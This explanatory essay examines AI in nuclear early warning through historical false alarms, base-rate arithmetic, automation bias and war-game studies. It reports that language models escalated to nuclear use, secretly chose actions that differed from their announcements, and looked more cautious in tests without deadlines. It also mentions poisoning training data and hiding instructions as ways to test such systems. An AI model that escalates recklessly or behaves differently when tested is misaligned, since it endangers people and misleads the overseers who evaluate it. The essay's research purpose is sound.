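A modern system would probably have caught the June 1980 error immediately, even without AI. NORAD responded with simple remedies, changing the format of the test messages and adding a display of what it was sending. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's numbers with the data directly from the sensors. A basic program could make that comparison in less than a second.

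AI might have made the same fault more dangerous. The staff were suspicious partly because the numbers looked absurd, and a language model might have turned those numbers into a plausible written assessment. Podvig adds that calling NORAD to check an AI assessment may not help if NORAD doesn't know how the AI produced it.

The simulated attack of 1979 would have been harder for AI to reject. It was designed to resemble a Soviet attack, so a system trained to recognise such attacks would probably have classified it as real. An AI that checked where the data came from might have done better. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) reports that the Air Force responded by building a separate site for testing software.

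Modern machine learning might well have prevented the 1983 false alarm, because a system trained on years of satellite images could learn what sunlight on clouds looks like. But the Soviet satellites had only recently entered full service, and the training data might not have included that unusual angle of the sun. Petrov had no experience of it either, but he could ask whether an attack with five missiles made sense. His reasoning worked in 1983, but it could fail against a real decapitation attack, which might use only a few missiles.

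Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked in June 1980, because people corrected the machines' error before anyone took irrevocable action. Podvig is more critical, because the staff kept giving weight to a display of random numbers even though they had sensor data showing no attack. He sees no good reason for the threat assessment conference. He thinks the procedures were based on the assumption that a Soviet attack could come at any minute, and that this assumption also shaped people's judgement.

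### One alarm in eleven

Suppose a country suffers one real attack and ten false alarms in a century, and its warning system never misses an attack. Only one alarm in 11 is real. If AI cuts false alarms to one per century, half of the alarms are real. That is a large improvement, but a leader who launched missiles at every alarm would still start a nuclear war by mistake half the time.

The assumed rate of one real attack per century may also be too high, since no country has attacked another with nuclear weapons since 1945. If real attacks are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false.

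| False alarms per century | Chance that an alarm is real, with one attack per century | With one attack per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 91% |

The American false alarm rate around 1980 was much higher than ten per century. In the 18 months to June 1980, NORAD and the other command posts held four threat assessment conferences, a rate of more than 260 per century. The computer errors of November 1979 and June 1980 caused two of them. The other two concerned a Soviet training launch and the remains of an old rocket falling out of orbit. In the same period, duty officers held 147 lower-level conferences about possible threats to North America.

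Most of these alarms were not very dangerous, because the officers knew that nearly all of them would be false. An alarm during a serious crisis is more likely to be real, but people are also more likely to believe a false one. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been much more dangerous if tensions had been higher or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests.

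How sure a leader needs to be also depends on the response. A 50 percent chance of attack is high enough to justify moving the president to safety but far too low to justify launching missiles, especially for a country whose submarines could still retaliate hours later.

Even precautions carry some risk, because the other country may be watching. After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet warning systems might detect an American alert and set off a chain reaction. An official replied that he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards. If both countries used AI to look for signs of attack, each system might treat the other side's precautions as evidence that an attack was coming.

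### A second kind of sensor

The United States tries to confirm every warning with two kinds of sensor that work differently, which officials call "dual phenomenology". Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, and radars then track the missile or its warheads. Sunlight on a cloud can trigger a false alarm from a heat sensor, but it doesn't produce a radar echo.

If the satellites raise ten false alarms per century and the radars wrongly confirm one in 1,000 of them, a confirmed false alarm happens about once in 10,000 years. With one real attack per century, a confirmed alarm is 99 percent likely to be real.

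This works only if the two kinds of sensor fail independently. If one false alarm in ten comes from an error in shared software that makes both the satellite and radar data appear to show an attack, a confirmed false alarm will happen about once a century. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real then falls back to about 50 percent, and the country loses nearly all the benefit of having both kinds of sensor.

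The 1979 alarm was a fault of this type. The simulated attack entered the computer that combined the sensor data, so having both satellites and radars could not prevent the false warning. Staff discovered the mistake by checking the sensor data directly.

AI could make shared faults more common. A single model that combines satellite and radar data might recognise an attack from clues too weak to mean much separately, but one error in the model could make the sensors appear to agree. Using a separate model for each sensor would help, though models trained on the same simulated attacks might make the same mistakes. A safer design would let officers see each sensor's data before any shared software processes it.

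In 1980 the command posts only partly had this safeguard. Data from the satellites and from the newest radars watching for submarine-launched missiles went directly to all four main posts. Data from the other radars went only to NORAD, which sent out its own analysis. In 1985 GAO reported that false events had continued, and that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically. Such differences can cause confusion, but they can also help expose an error, as they did in June 1980, when the command posts saw different numbers.

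According to the National Security Archive, American satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning of a Soviet land-based missile, while the early radars gave about 15. Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning therefore used up 10 to 15 minutes. Faster software can't remove that delay, because the radar can't detect the missile until it rises above the horizon.

### Better warning and more time

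Despite these problems, there is a good case for using AI in early warning. Modern satellites and radars produce far more data than people can examine in a few minutes. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the hope that AI will reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Fewer missed attacks would also help deterrence, since an attacker could not count on surprise.

AI could also speed up the work between detection and decision. If officers need five minutes to compare the data, rule out errors and brief the president, and AI cuts this to one, the president gains four minutes. Brzezinski thought Carter would have only three to seven minutes to decide on retaliation, so this might double the time available. The benefit disappears if the military then demands a decision four minutes sooner.

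Warning systems would gain the most time by detecting preparations for an attack, such as submarines leaving port or officials moving to bunkers, hours or days before any launch. But these signs are ambiguous. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression. Better software would not have solved this problem. The program contributed to a war scare in 1983, when the Soviets raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

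A promising and less risky use of AI would be to look for reasons to doubt an alarm. During the false alarm of June 1980, such a system could have detected within seconds that the sensors disagreed with the display and that the false numbers were full of twos. It might occasionally cast doubt on a real attack, but a country with secure submarines could survive that mistake better than a launch in response to a false alarm.

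### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much, even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues asked students to watch gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer assistant that was usually right. When it failed to report an event, they responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the same events among students without an assistant. When the assistant recommended something the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed its advice about 65 percent of the time.

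In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to military work by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introductory course might make officers more likely to trust AI too much, though survey respondents are under much less pressure than an officer with minutes to judge an attack.

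Reducing false alarms could make automation bias worse. Officers around 1980 saw false indications often enough to be sceptical of them, and one State Department adviser complained of "complacency". If AI cut false alarms to one per century, almost no officer would ever have seen one, and the crew on duty when it happened would have good reason to trust the machine. Realistic drills could help, as long as the simulated attacks stay out of the live system.

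### Language models in war games

Language models could also advise leaders on how to respond to an attack, and researchers have tested how such advice might turn out. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an influential early experiment in 2024, using five models that are now very old. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the models played the leaders of eight imaginary countries. Over 14 simulated days, they chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to war. Every model escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few games ended in nuclear attacks.

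In *AI Arms and Influence*, the strategist Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

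In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefields. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game randomly made some nuclear actions more extreme to represent accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Threats didn't work well, since opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions.

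GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game. With one, it used them every time and won 75 percent of its games. A safety test without a deadline would have made the model look much more cautious than it was. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne cannot be certain that the deadline caused the difference.

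The rules probably explain some of the violence. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. The models therefore had a reason to use nuclear weapons that a real president, who would have to govern the country afterwards, would not have. Payne also gave them leaders loosely based on those of the Cold War, including one prone to dramatic gestures.

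CSIS and Scale AI used a different method and got a less alarming result. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied the country and the wording. They put each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but the models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

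The length of Payne's games could explain part of the difference between these results. The games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear attack, 47 percent of the games would include at least one. An adviser that rarely recommends a nuclear attack could therefore still be dangerous in a long crisis. The gap between 47 and 95 percent may come from Payne's rules, or from the way each side's escalation encouraged the other's.

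The models in the CSIS study were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same question all agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president and a defence secretary who separately asked the same question could get opposite advice. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would reduce this problem, but a consistent model isn't necessarily a cautious one. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers.

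The models' answers also varied with the country they advised. They chose nuclear threats or attacks in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different forces and policies. A difference caused by language is harder to defend. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear attack far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

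### Are people any better?

Unlike Payne or Jensen and colleagues, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared their models with people playing the same game. Their 2024 study involved 214 national security experts and a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed significantly when the researchers changed the scenario. In his summary of the study, Payne adds that the models failed to account for meaningful differences between opponents.

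Human players aren't always cautious either. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues let groups of officers, officials and academics hack an opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, 11 to 21 percent of the groups that had this ability launched a nuclear attack. Evaluating AI advice therefore requires comparing leaders who have it with leaders who don't, not just showing that AI sometimes recommends nuclear war in a game. None of these experiments made that comparison.

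Simulated games are good at finding faults. If a model changes its recommendation when somebody adds a deadline, officials should know this before they rely on the model. But the games can't measure how often a real AI adviser would recommend a nuclear attack, because a military system would probably have its own instructions, secret data and restrictions, and people would question its advice. Models also change so quickly that companies have already replaced most of those in these studies.

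A game cannot reproduce the fear of a real nuclear war either. Payne suggests that this fear may have restrained human leaders and that models may lack it. That is plausible, but human players in a war game also know that nobody will die.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government might automate retaliation to make its threats more believable. A nuclear threat is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal, but a computer would carry it out anyway. Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, and so wins if the other driver notices in time.

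Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments in Britain. They asked people to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one version, President Putin threatens a nuclear attack and keeps control of the decision to launch. In another, an AI system will launch at least one nuclear weapon automatically if Russian sensors detect the missiles or aircraft.

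| Participants | Did automation make a nuclear attack seem more likely? | Did it make people more willing to back down? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | No clear effect |
| 117 members of parliament, 2024 | No clear effect | Yes: support for defying the threat fell by about 9 points |

The second and third experiments used milder wording, without the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The politicians put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 39 percent whether or not Russia automated the threat, but they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest they may have felt less certain of their estimates, or thought it would be easier to justify backing down from a machine.

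This is moderate evidence that automation could help a government threaten others. The result probably exaggerates the benefit, because the participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis, NATO might suspect a bluff, and Russia would struggle to prove otherwise without revealing how the system worked.

The experiments measured only how dangerous people thought the system was. In the first one, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 percentage points. The politicians gave nearly the same estimate for both threats, at 28 and 26 percent. The public's view seems sounder, because the imaginary Russian system, unlike Perimeter, would react to aircraft, which air defences have often misidentified. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves warn governments against automating nuclear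 launches.

### AI in today's nuclear command systems

The clearest public evidence of AI in nuclear command comes from the United States. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, simpler forms of AI already help to run American early-warning sensors. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that it was "exploring all possible technologies" to modernise nuclear command. He hoped AI would improve decisions and speed up data-sharing with allies, but also wanted research on how it could fail unexpectedly. No public evidence shows that the United States uses a language model to advise the president on nuclear retaliation.

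Outsiders know much less about Russia and China, including whether Russia's Perimeter system now uses AI. China is building up its early-warning satellites and radars, and the Pentagon believes China wants to be able to launch on warning. Operators of a newer system have less experience of false alarms, as Soviet operators did in 1983. China might therefore gain more than the United States from AI that recognised harmless events, but it would also have fewer real examples to train and test it on.

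The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon and the agency that maintains American warheads write a common procedure for assessing these risks. Testers would measure how often a model invents facts, using realistic and probably secret data. They would also attack the system by corrupting its training data or hiding instructions in the information it reads. Hart and Goldwater had a similar fear in 1980, that officers might not recognise a real attack after false data had confused them.

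The federation also wants operators to take part in the tests while tired, distracted or under pressure. This may be the most important part of the proposal, because a model and an officer can each perform well alone but badly together. Testers could replay the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 with changed details, mix them with simulations of real attacks, and compare crews with and without AI advice. If the crews with AI advice believed more of the false alarms, even a more accurate model might make the country less safe.
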